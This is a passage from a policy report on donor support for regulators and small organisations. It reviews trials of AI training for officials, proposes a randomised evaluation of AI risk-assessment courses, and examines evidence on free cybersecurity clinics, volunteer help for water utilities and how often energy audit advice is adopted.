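A donor who judged the Indian regulator's programme by the number of inspections would have called it a success. A donor to an AI regulator would make the same mistake by counting completed assessments when the assessors had spent their time on harmless scheduling tools. New staff at an AI regulator will probably do more good if they concentrate on the systems that look most dangerous, and if the regulator is willing to impose a serious penalty when they find a problem. The Indian regulator still had poor information about pollution,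 and Duflo and colleagues expect that better monitoring would have reduced emissions. That supports paying for risk assessment as well as for more inspectors.

A second experiment covered 473 of the same plants, which had to submit reports from outside auditors. The plants chose and paid these auditors, who had a history of inaccurate reports. When the researchers made the auditors less dependent on the plants and more accountable to the regulator, they reported more truthfully and pollution fell. AI companies are also hiring their own auditors under the White House accord, so changing whom those auditors depend on may help more than adding audits.

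Lead paint offers a more hopeful example of donor-funded help to a regulator. The Lead Exposure Elimination Project, a charity, tested paint on sale in Malawi and took the results to the national standards bureau, which agreed to start checking paint for lead. When the charity tested the market again, lead paint's share had fallen. Paint tests are much better evidence than a count of officials trained. But without a similar country that received no help, they cannot show how much of the improvement was due to the charity, because manufacturers may have been changing their recipes anyway.

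Lead paint is also an easier problem than AI. A laboratory can measure the lead in a tin of paint, and manufacturers can replace the lead with other ingredients. Regulators cannot use a single measurement to determine whether an AI system is safe.

### Evaluations of AI courses

The largest trial of AI training for officials also comes from Pakistan. For *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) built JudgeGPT, an assistant that helps judges search laws and past rulings, and randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges to three groups. The first group received the assistant and a course on using it, the second received access to AI and a general course on technology and law, and the third received only the general course. Because the first two groups both had access to AI, comparing them shows the effect of targeted training.

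The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs* reports that judges trained in six 90-minute lectures over three weeks resolved 1,848 more cases per district each year. Judges who took the targeted course were also more likely to use the tool. The increase in resolved cases is an effect on the court's work, several steps further along the results chain than the responses to a confidence survey.

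People want more than speed from judges. Telkom University's *Pakistani judges give their verdict on JudgeGPT* (2026) quotes the law professor John Zeleznikow, who finds it unclear whether the quality of justice has improved. In about a fifth of their prompts, the judges handed much of the work to the AI, for example by asking it for the best decision. Training reduced that share, which suggests that a course can make officials use AI more carefully, but does not show that they could tell a court administrator whether JudgeGPT was safe to buy.

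*AI Education as State Capacity* (Mehmood, Naseer and Chen, 2024) reports another trial in Pakistan, closer to general AI education, which randomly assigned elite civil servants to training in AI. The paper examines the effects of officials' knowledge of AI and their receptiveness to it. Receptiveness is a strange goal for risk assessors, who sometimes need to be less receptive than everyone else involved.

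*The Main Barrier to AI Adoption in the Public Sector* (2026) describes a course on AI techniques, risks and applications for public servants in Brazil's Federal District. Officials in the health department's internal control office learned the limits of the technology, and a responsible official and the head of the unit had to check every document the AI drafted. The study reports productivity gains in two cases. But the office also received an AI tool built for its own legal work, so it is hard to know how much of its improvement came from the course.

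Both JudgeGPT and the Brazilian course concern officials who use AI to do their existing jobs. An evaluation of risk assessment training would instead need to measure whether officials find the dangerous flaw in a system, ask for the missing evidence and make a better decision about the system.

### A feasible test

Such an evaluation is possible, and the trials above already include parts of it. A donor could start with a course that has 200 places and 400 suitable applicants, meaning people who expect to review at least one AI system in the coming year. This would include purchasing officers and technical staff at regulators but exclude most of the frontline workers in a mass online course.

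A lottery within each agency would allocate the places. The other 200 applicants would take an unrelated course of the same length, as the self-help group did in Pakistan, and get the AI course a year later. The JudgeGPT team's entry in the AEA RCT Registry shows that this can work on a large scale with busy officials. In October 2024 the team assigned 580 judges to different batches, some of whom took a placebo course.

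If several officials write assessments together, the lottery should choose whole offices, because graduates would otherwise pass on what they had learned to colleagues in the other group. Choosing offices would mean the trial needs about 40% more people, assuming five officials per office and a modest correlation (0.1) between their results.

All 400 officials would first review the same two files from invented vendors. One file would contain planted faults: a dosing tool tested only in dry weather, a missing false alarm rate and a contract that did not let the buyer switch the AI off. The other would describe a sound product with adequate tests. Graduates should find more faults in the bad file without inventing any in the good one. If they rejected both products, the course would have made them more suspicious of AI but no better at judging it. Repeating the exercise with new files after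 a year would show whether the skill had faded.

The more important part would use real assessments. The agencies would hand over every AI assessment the officials wrote in the following twelve months, and an editor would remove names, dates and any phrases from the course. Removing the phrases matters because the American judges used more economic language after their course, and a scorer who recognised it could guess who had attended. The JudgeGPT team planned something similar, and its outcomes in the AEA RCT Registry include quality measures based on written rulings.

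Two specialists would then score each assessment without knowing which group the official belonged to. They would judge whether it identified the serious risks, asked for evidence the vendor had left out and made a recommendation that followed from its findings. The evaluators would also record what the agency did next, since Ghana's experience suggests that managers will ignore some excellent assessments.

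The number of assessments needed depends on how large an effect the donor hopes to find. Suppose that untrained officials ask for missing evidence in 40% of their assessments. This table shows how many assessments each group must produce for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement, at the usual 5% level of significance:

| Share after training | Improvement | Assessments needed in each group |
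|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 points | About 95 |
| 55% | 15 points | About 170 |
| 50% | 10 points | About 385 |
| 44% | 4 points | About 2,400 |

With one assessment per official, 200 people in each group would be enough to detect a 15-point improvement. If only half of them had an AI system to review that year, the trial could reliably detect only an improvement of about 20 points, which would be a large effect for a short course. Recruiting from agencies that buy AI often, or combining several rounds of the course, would therefore be sensible.

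People who win a place but do not turn up should stay in the course group for the analysis. They may be busier or less interested than the rest, and removing them would make the course look better than it is. The British evaluators did this with the seven people in their analysis who had places but did not attend.

If each scorer spent three hours on an assessment and charged $100 an hour, scoring 400 assessments twice would cost $240,000, about 5% of Google.org's grant to Apolitical. Money is probably a smaller obstacle than confidentiality, since agencies will not want outsiders to read assessments that reveal trade secrets or security weaknesses. Scorers could work inside the agency or sign the same confidentiality agreements as its contractors.

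The donor should not choose the scorers or control publication, especially if it sells AI. The evaluators could register the outcomes before the lottery, which the Pakistani statistics trial did not do, and commit to publishing the results even if the course changes nothing.

A lottery would not work for an online course with unlimited places. Its provider could instead copy the Brazilian design by inviting a random half of an agency's purchasing staff and later comparing everyone invited with everyone not invited. Many people ignore invitations, however, and if the effect were only 4 points, as it was for the mayors, the trial would need thousands of assessments, more than most agencies write in a year. The provider could reduce that number by getting managers to reserve working time for the course, so that most of those invited took it.

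## Whether small organisations act on free risk analysis

At a water utility with three employees, the operator who receives a free assessment probably also has to carry out its advice. Uptake therefore matters as much to a donor as the quality of the analysis. If half of the utilities that hear of an offer accept it, half of those complete the assessment, and half of those act on it, the donor has changed something at one in eight.

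The fullest evidence on uptake concerns cyber security, because students, volunteers and coaches have been giving small organisations free help with it for several years, though the federal energy audits of small factories have better records of what clients did afterwards. Assessments of AI systems are much rarer. George Mason University in Virginia runs a free "Cybersecurity + AI Clinic" whose clients can include small utilities and community health clinics, but the National Security Institute's *Partner with the TEACH Cybersecurity + AI Clinic* mainly advertises cyber security help, such as check-ups, emergency plans and staff training. The results below all concern cyber security or energy.

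Findings about free cybersecurity assessments should carry over fairly well to AI assessments on staff time, since the same busy operator would have to read a report on an AI dosing tool. They carry over less well on the fixes. Turning on multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) costs little and works much the same way everywhere, while putting a hard limit on the doses may need the vendor's help. But a utility that gets an AI assessment before it buys can act on an unfavourable one by not signing the contract, which takes no staff time.

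### Student clinics

University cyber security clinics follow the model of law school clinics, in which students do real work for clients who could not otherwise afford it. At George Mason University, each team of three or four students takes one client, with support from instructors. The first clients included a free medical clinic and a Washington charity, according to the university's *From the Classroom to the Community* (2026). Students at Tufts University's clinic commit to about ten hours a week.

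*Toward an Empirical Probabilistic Risk Manifestation Model of Organizational Cybersecurity in SMEs* (Nurjahan, Eiler and colleagues, 2026) describes how one clinic carries out an assessment. The client first signs an agreement on what the clinic's students may test. It then answers 93 standard questions about its security in an interview and a follow-up questionnaire. The students scan its network for weaknesses, compare its settings with recommended ones and briefly monitor its systems. The process takes four to seven weeks. Over two years the clinic assessed 22 businesses, the largest with about 200 employees, and recorded 281 weaknesses, about 13 per client.

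Other clinics ask for less access. DePaul University's *Cybersecurity Services Offered* says that students can work without touching the client's network, and that they look for free or cheap improvements, such as new procedures and simple changes to settings. Clinics also have to protect what they learn. Some give students separate laptops for client work and hide clients' names in coursework, according to Lawfare's *How to Start a Cybersecurity Clinic*.

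Much of the money comes from Google.org. It pledged $20 million in 2023, beginning with grants of $500,000 to each of ten clinics, and set aside half of the total to open new ones (Fore and Suarez, 2023, *Google is providing $20 million to university-based cybersecurity clinics*). Google also offered volunteer mentors and scholarships for its own cyber security certificate. Funding from all sources, including federal agencies and states, has since passed $25 million.

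In 2025 the 56 clinics in the international Consortium of Cybersecurity Clinics helped 713 organisations, according to Claremont Graduate University's *The Consortium of Cybersecurity Clinics 2025 Highlights* (2026). They also trained 2,238 students. Nearly half of the organisations worked in critical infrastructure, which here includes schools and local governments as well as utilities.

The annual figure of 713 organisations is hard to reconcile with the consortium's running total. In a Business Wire release from October 2025, its membership director counted more than 850 organisations since 2021. Inland Cyber Defense Clinic's *Celebrating 5 Years of Collective Impact* (2026) put the total at more than 900 the following June. At 713 a year, the total should have risen by about 475 in those eight months, but it rose by only about 50. The annual figure may include lighter help, such as a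 single training session, or the running total may be out of date. If 900 is right, the clinics have raised about $28,000 for each organisation helped. That is more than twice the $12,000 in the earlier invented example of a dosing tool assessment, although the clinics' money also trains students.

All these figures measure outputs, though there are some encouraging stories about what clients did next. Tufts Now's *The new Cybersecurity Clinic pairs computer science students with small organizations* (2024) quotes a student who was pleased to have brought about a change at a client. Leaders of a school district in upstate New York told their local clinic that its students had done better than the commercial testers the district had used before. But people promoting the clinics chose these examples, and the consortium's highlights give no count of the recommendations clients carried out.

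Nurjahan and colleagues' research questions don't cover this either. A clinic that scans its clients' networks could find out with fairly little work by repeating the scan six months later. It would then know which weaknesses remained without relying on the client's word.

### Volunteers at rural water utilities

DEF CON Franklin began in late 2024 as a joint effort by the DEF CON hacker conference, the University of Chicago's public policy school and the National Rural Water Association. The association finds water utilities that want help, and Franklin matches them with volunteer cyber security professionals. Some volunteers only answer questions on calls, while others visit the plant. They help staff change default passwords, turn on multifactor authentication, map the network and write a plan for a cyberattack. Jake Braun, who founded Franklin, told Cybersecurity Dive that almost none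 of the utilities had such a plan.

By August 2026 Franklin had sent 27 volunteers to 21 utilities in seven states and was still working with six of them. Braun says most of the projects were meant to solve a few problems and end, after which the utility could still call its volunteer. Some utilities dropped out because more urgent work, such as replacing lead pipes, took all their time, but Franklin has not said how many. Five of the six remaining utilities came from the original group of seven, so the early recruits either were keener or had more to do.

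The best-documented success is in Wilder, Idaho, where Chelsie Johnson, the superintendent of public works, is responsible for supplying water to about 1,500 people. Over a few meetings, her volunteer listed improvements, which he says she carried out impressively. Johnson then showed officials from neighbouring towns how to set up multifactor authentication. If towns often share what they learn this way, counts of utilities helped will understate Franklin's effect. But Wilder is one town, and Johnson may be unusually energetic.

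Franklin also concluded that most of the free services security companies offer to water utilities were useless to them. Braun called these services "free like a puppy". One kind of offer gave away software licences but required the utility to buy an expensive device first. Another provided free monitoring, but only a paid consultant could interpret the results. Utilities were under pressure to explain why they had turned these offers down, and Braun says they could not afford them. Donors could easily make the same mistake with AI by giving a utility a free tool to test its dosing software when nobody there can interpret the results.

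The volunteers had to adjust too. Many worked for large organisations and expected a small utility to change its technology far more quickly than it could. Franklin now prepares volunteers and utilities before they meet.

Even a well-run volunteer scheme can reach only a tiny part of the sector. Twenty-one utilities make up about one in 2,400 of the country's community water systems. SiliconANGLE (2026) compares the volunteers with some 150,000 water and wastewater systems of every kind, which makes the gap look larger.

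In August Franklin therefore announced it would pay five security companies to monitor utilities serving fewer than 10,000 people. The companies' software watches a utility's network and raises an alert when it detects a possible attack or weakness. The utility can fix the problem itself or ask for a volunteer. Volunteers will also connect the utilities to the service, a step that turned out to be one of the most expensive in the process. Craigslist founder Craig Newmark provided the first money, but Braun expects the federal government will eventually have to pay.

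The new service takes over network monitoring, but it could still produce more alerts than a small staff can handle. Braun told Cybersecurity Dive about a utility with two employees, one of whom also ran the town's Fourth of July parade. Franklin could send them alerts all day, he said, but "there's nobody to go do anything with it". The offer of a volunteer to make repairs is therefore probably more valuable to such a utility than the alerts.

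### The Cyber Readiness Institute's pilot

The Cyber Readiness Institute, an American non-profit, gave water utilities a free online course in basic cybersecurity and a coach. Microsoft sponsored the pilot, and the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, was a partner. Each utility chose one employee as its "Cyber Leader", who worked through lessons on passwords, software updates, fraudulent emails and safe file storage, and met the coach regularly.

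To finish, the leader had to submit written security policies, a list of equipment and a plan for responding to an attack, and confirm that the utility had trained its employees. Completion is therefore a better measure than attendance at a course. The pilot trained 551 employees and contractors.

The institute hoped to work with up to 200 utilities over two years. It reports that 113 expressed interest, 72 began the course and 43 finished, which is 60% of those that began and 38% of those that expressed interest. The course was supposed to take about six weeks, but most participants needed much longer.

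Cyber Readiness Institute's *Water Utilities Need Cyber Support* presents coaching as the key to these results. It says that 76.7% of the utilities with a coach completed the programme, against 23.3% of those without one. These cannot be completion rates. Twelve utilities chose to work without a coach, which leaves 60 with one, and 76.7% of 60 is 46, more than all the utilities that finished. The two percentages also add up to exactly 100, as shares of a single group would. They match 33 and 10 of the 43 finishers:

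| | Began | Finished, if the percentages are completion rates | Finished, if they are shares of the 43 finishers |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a coach | 60 | 46 | 33 |
| Without a coach | 12 | 2.8 | 10 |
| Total | 72 | 48.8 | 43 |

The second reading is almost certainly right, and it reverses the institute's conclusion. It means that 55% of the coached utilities finished, compared with 83% of the others.

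The pilot provides no evidence that coaching raises completion, and little evidence that it lowers it. Only twelve utilities went without a coach, and a gap in completion this large would arise by chance about one time in ten even if coaching made no difference. The utilities also chose whether to have a coach. Those that declined may already have had someone who understood computers, and those that accepted may have been struggling from the start. The institute could have measured the effect of coaching by offering coaches to a randomly chosen half of the utilities.

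The institute uses this result to argue that governments should pay for more hands-on help. That may well be right, but the case has to rest on other evidence, such as what utilities said about their lack of staff.

In a feedback survey, the institute asked why utilities might not act on what they had learned. The most common answers were a lack of security staff (26 responses), money (24) and guidance on how to carry out the advice (13). Some respondents were their utility's only employee. These answers fit Franklin's experience and don't depend on the faulty percentages.

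More than 90% of the 57 people who answered the survey said they understood the basics better, and a similar share said they were likely to act. Those are opinions and intentions, which are easy to report. The institute says the survey covered utilities that completed the programme, but only 43 did, so it is also unclear who the 57 were. Some utilities may have sent more than one answer, or some respondents may not have finished the programme.

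The pilot was meant for small and medium-sized utilities, but roughly equal numbers of small, medium and large ones took part. Since most American water systems are small, large ones were heavily over-represented. Completion rates were similar across the three groups, but this is weak evidence that size makes little difference, because the small utilities that signed up had already found someone with time to try.

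### How much energy advice manufacturers followed

None of the cyber security programmes counted how much of its advice clients carried out, whereas the federal energy audits did so for decades. The 53% adoption rate that Anderson and Newell found may be a little too high, because the auditors counted a project as adopted if the plant had done it or would definitely do it within another twelve months. Some of those plans probably fell through, and some plants carried out only part of a project, such as replacing half of the lights.

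Adoption varied widely between plants. About 22% adopted every energy recommendation in the data, 58% adopted some and 20% adopted none.

Later figures are slightly lower. *Analysis of US Industrial Assessment Centers (IACs) implementation* covers 20,290 assessments from 1981 to 2022 and reports that 47% of their 151,198 recommendations were implemented. The rate was stable despite four decades of changing technology and energy prices. A donor funding free AI assessments should probably expect organisations to follow no more than about half of the advice, and quite possibly less, since an AI assessment may not save the utility any money.

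Some of the adopted projects would have gone ahead anyway. Stephen, Tennant and colleagues (2019) surveyed firms that had received audits between 2009 and 2013. Of those that replied, 31% said they would have sought an audit elsewhere if the free one had not existed. Firms had already planned 26% of the energy-saving measures. Allowing for this, Stephen and colleagues estimated that the programme was responsible for 21 million of the 54 million units of energy saved from 1997 to 2013, or about 39%.

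That estimate is rough, because only 26% of firms answered the survey and Stephen and colleagues chose to count half of the measures that firms had considered but not planned. If the 39% applied to the number of projects as well as to the energy saved, the audits would have led firms to carry out about 20 of every 100 recommendations that they would not have carried out otherwise. With about four energy recommendations per plant and a federal cost of about $14,000 per audit, each additional change would have cost about $16,000, not counting the value of training the students or of any advice that was not about energy.

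Stephen and colleagues also compared audited firms with similar unaudited firms, and found no sign that the audited firms' sales or employment grew more. This is not surprising, because saving a few thousand dollars on energy makes little difference to a business with sales in the millions.

A small randomised trial in Jinan, China, gives firmer evidence of cause and effect. *When “Low-Hanging Fruit” Are Beyond Reach* (Karplus and Zhang, 2022) reports that 110 of 231 metal-machining firms agreed to a visit. Of these, 48 later took part in the trial, which gave some of them tailored advice on saving energy. The advice lowered the price the firms paid for each unit of electricity but did not significantly reduce the amount they used.

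Most of the saving came from one recommendation, to adjust the settings of the firm's connection to the grid. Some managers had chosen settings that made their electricity unnecessarily expensive. Better-managed firms were more likely to follow the advice, but badly managed firms saved more on the price of electricity, because many had never tracked their energy costs and had missed easy savings.

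Free AI assessments could easily run into the same problem. A utility that has no list of its AI products may be the least likely to act on an assessment and have the most to gain from one. A donor who supports only organisations that look well prepared will get better adoption figures, but may do less good. Adoption figures alone would also have hidden the fact that the Chinese firms' energy use did not clearly fall.

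### What makes organisations more likely to act

Low upfront cost is the best-supported factor. Anderson and Newell cite surveys in which most small firms regarded $5,000 as a large investment whatever the return, and projects of $10,000 or more often needed approval from higher up. This supports DePaul's preference for cheap fixes and suggests that an AI assessor should separate fixes the utility can make this week from those that need a town council vote.

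Organisations may reject a cheap change if it is a nuisance. Changes to factories' operations, such as new schedules or maintenance routines, cost an average of $2,600 and paid for themselves quickly, but plants adopted just half of them. Anderson and Newell suggest that some had hidden costs, such as a temporary shutdown. Plants adopted 60% of the projects on motors and other equipment, which cost twice as much. A utility might similarly be more willing to set a hard limit on an AI tool's doses once than to have its operator approve every dose, even though neither requires new equipment.

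The order of the advice also seems to matter. Muthulingam, Corbett and colleagues (2013), in *Energy Efficiency in Small and Medium-Sized Manufacturing Firms*, studied more than 100,000 recommendations from the same audits. Moving a recommendation one place down the list reduced its chance of adoption as much as raising its upfront cost by at least 17%. Firms also got about 3% more of the possible energy savings for the money they chose to invest when the list began with the projects that paid for themselves fastest. The order was not assigned at random, so the best ideas may have come first for reasons missing from the data. But an assessor can put the most important fix first at no extra cost. For a dosing tool, that would be the fix that prevents the most harm, which may not be the one that saves the most money.

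Long lists of recommendations had a much smaller effect. Each extra one lowered the energy savings adopted by about 1%, so an assessor does not need to leave out a real danger to keep the report short.

Shorter assessments could help busy organisations finish them. Nurjahan and colleagues grouped the weaknesses they found into eight areas of security and calculated what a clinic would miss if it dropped some of them. Keeping six areas cut the number of questions by 24%, to about 71 on a 93-question form, and still found 97% of the critical weaknesses. Keeping five cut it by 45%, to about 51, and found 89%. These figures come from the same 22 businesses they had already assessed, so a short form might miss more elsewhere. They did not test whether more clients would complete it. Shortening an AI risk assessment in the same way would require a record of real faults in AI products at small organisations,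 which nobody has yet collected on that scale.

Uptake is also higher when a trusted organisation does the recruiting. The Cyber Readiness Institute telephoned more than 1,100 utilities, but only a handful of them began the programme. Most of the utilities that enrolled and finished came through trade associations. More than half of the entrants from associations finished, against a third of the rest. The exact numbers are doubtful, because the institute reports 161 expressions of interest from its calls but only 113 for the whole pilot. Associations may partly have passed on their best-organised members, but so few of the telephoned utilities joined that the difference is still worth taking seriously. Franklin also relied on the rural water association to vouch for it, because plant operators are often wary of strangers who promise free help.

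Another test of this approach began in July, when WaterISAC (2026) and the rural water association started offering a free year of membership to utilities that serve fewer than 10,000 people. Members receive security alerts, briefings and webinars. The two organisations plan to evaluate participation and the overall effect, but applications remain open until the end of December, so there are no results yet. Because membership mostly provides information, it would be useful to measure whether the utilities act on it.

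Lack of staff seems to be a much bigger obstacle at utilities than at factories. It accounted for only 7% of the energy projects that factories rejected, whereas 26 of the 57 answers in the water survey mentioned a lack of security staff. The first figure covers actual refusals, while the second covers reasons a utility might not act. But the gap is wide, and the factories had an average of 170 employees, so small utilities probably need someone to make the changes with them, as Franklin's volunteers do. No trial has compared that kind of help with a written report.

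A donor could also use the time that operators already have to spend on training. During the pilot, one operator submitted a certificate of completion for the Cyber Readiness Institute's course and asked for credit. New York then approved the course for four hours of the continuing education that wastewater operators need to renew their licences. A short course on testing AI products could qualify in the same way. Credit would give operators a reason to take the course, but they would still have to find time for the repairs.

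### Whether incidents became rarer

None of these cyber security programmes has shown that its help reduced the number of incidents. The outcomes in Nurjahan and colleagues' model, such as unauthorised access and financial loss, come from assessment reports, which describe what a weakness could lead to rather than attacks that happened.

The Cyber Readiness Institute notes that no surveyed utility reported a ransomware attack (in which criminals lock an organisation's files and demand payment) during the pilot. This is very weak evidence that the training prevented attacks. If each of 57 utilities had a 1% chance of such an attack in a year, there would be a 56% chance that none suffered one, even if the training had no effect. The pilot also had no comparison group.

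A convincing study would have to be far larger. If 2% of small utilities suffer a serious cyberattack each year and free help halves that risk, researchers would need about 2,300 utilities that received help and 2,300 that did not to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference within a year. Franklin has helped 21, and the Cyber Readiness Institute's pilot began with 72.

Franklin's new monitoring service could make such a study possible if it grows to the tens of thousands of utilities that Braun wants. Researchers could connect every utility to the service and draw lots to decide which ones get a volunteer's help first. They would have to monitor both groups, because monitoring reveals attacks that would otherwise go unnoticed and would make a group look less safe if only that group had it. While the scheme is still small, they could use the same lottery to compare how many known weaknesses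 each group has fixed after six months.

A similar study of AI would be harder, because no shared service tracks when a dosing tool gives bad advice. Donors could start by paying to have the tools log every dose that an operator overrides. With data from a few hundred utilities, researchers could then check whether those that had received an assessment caught more of the tool's mistakes.
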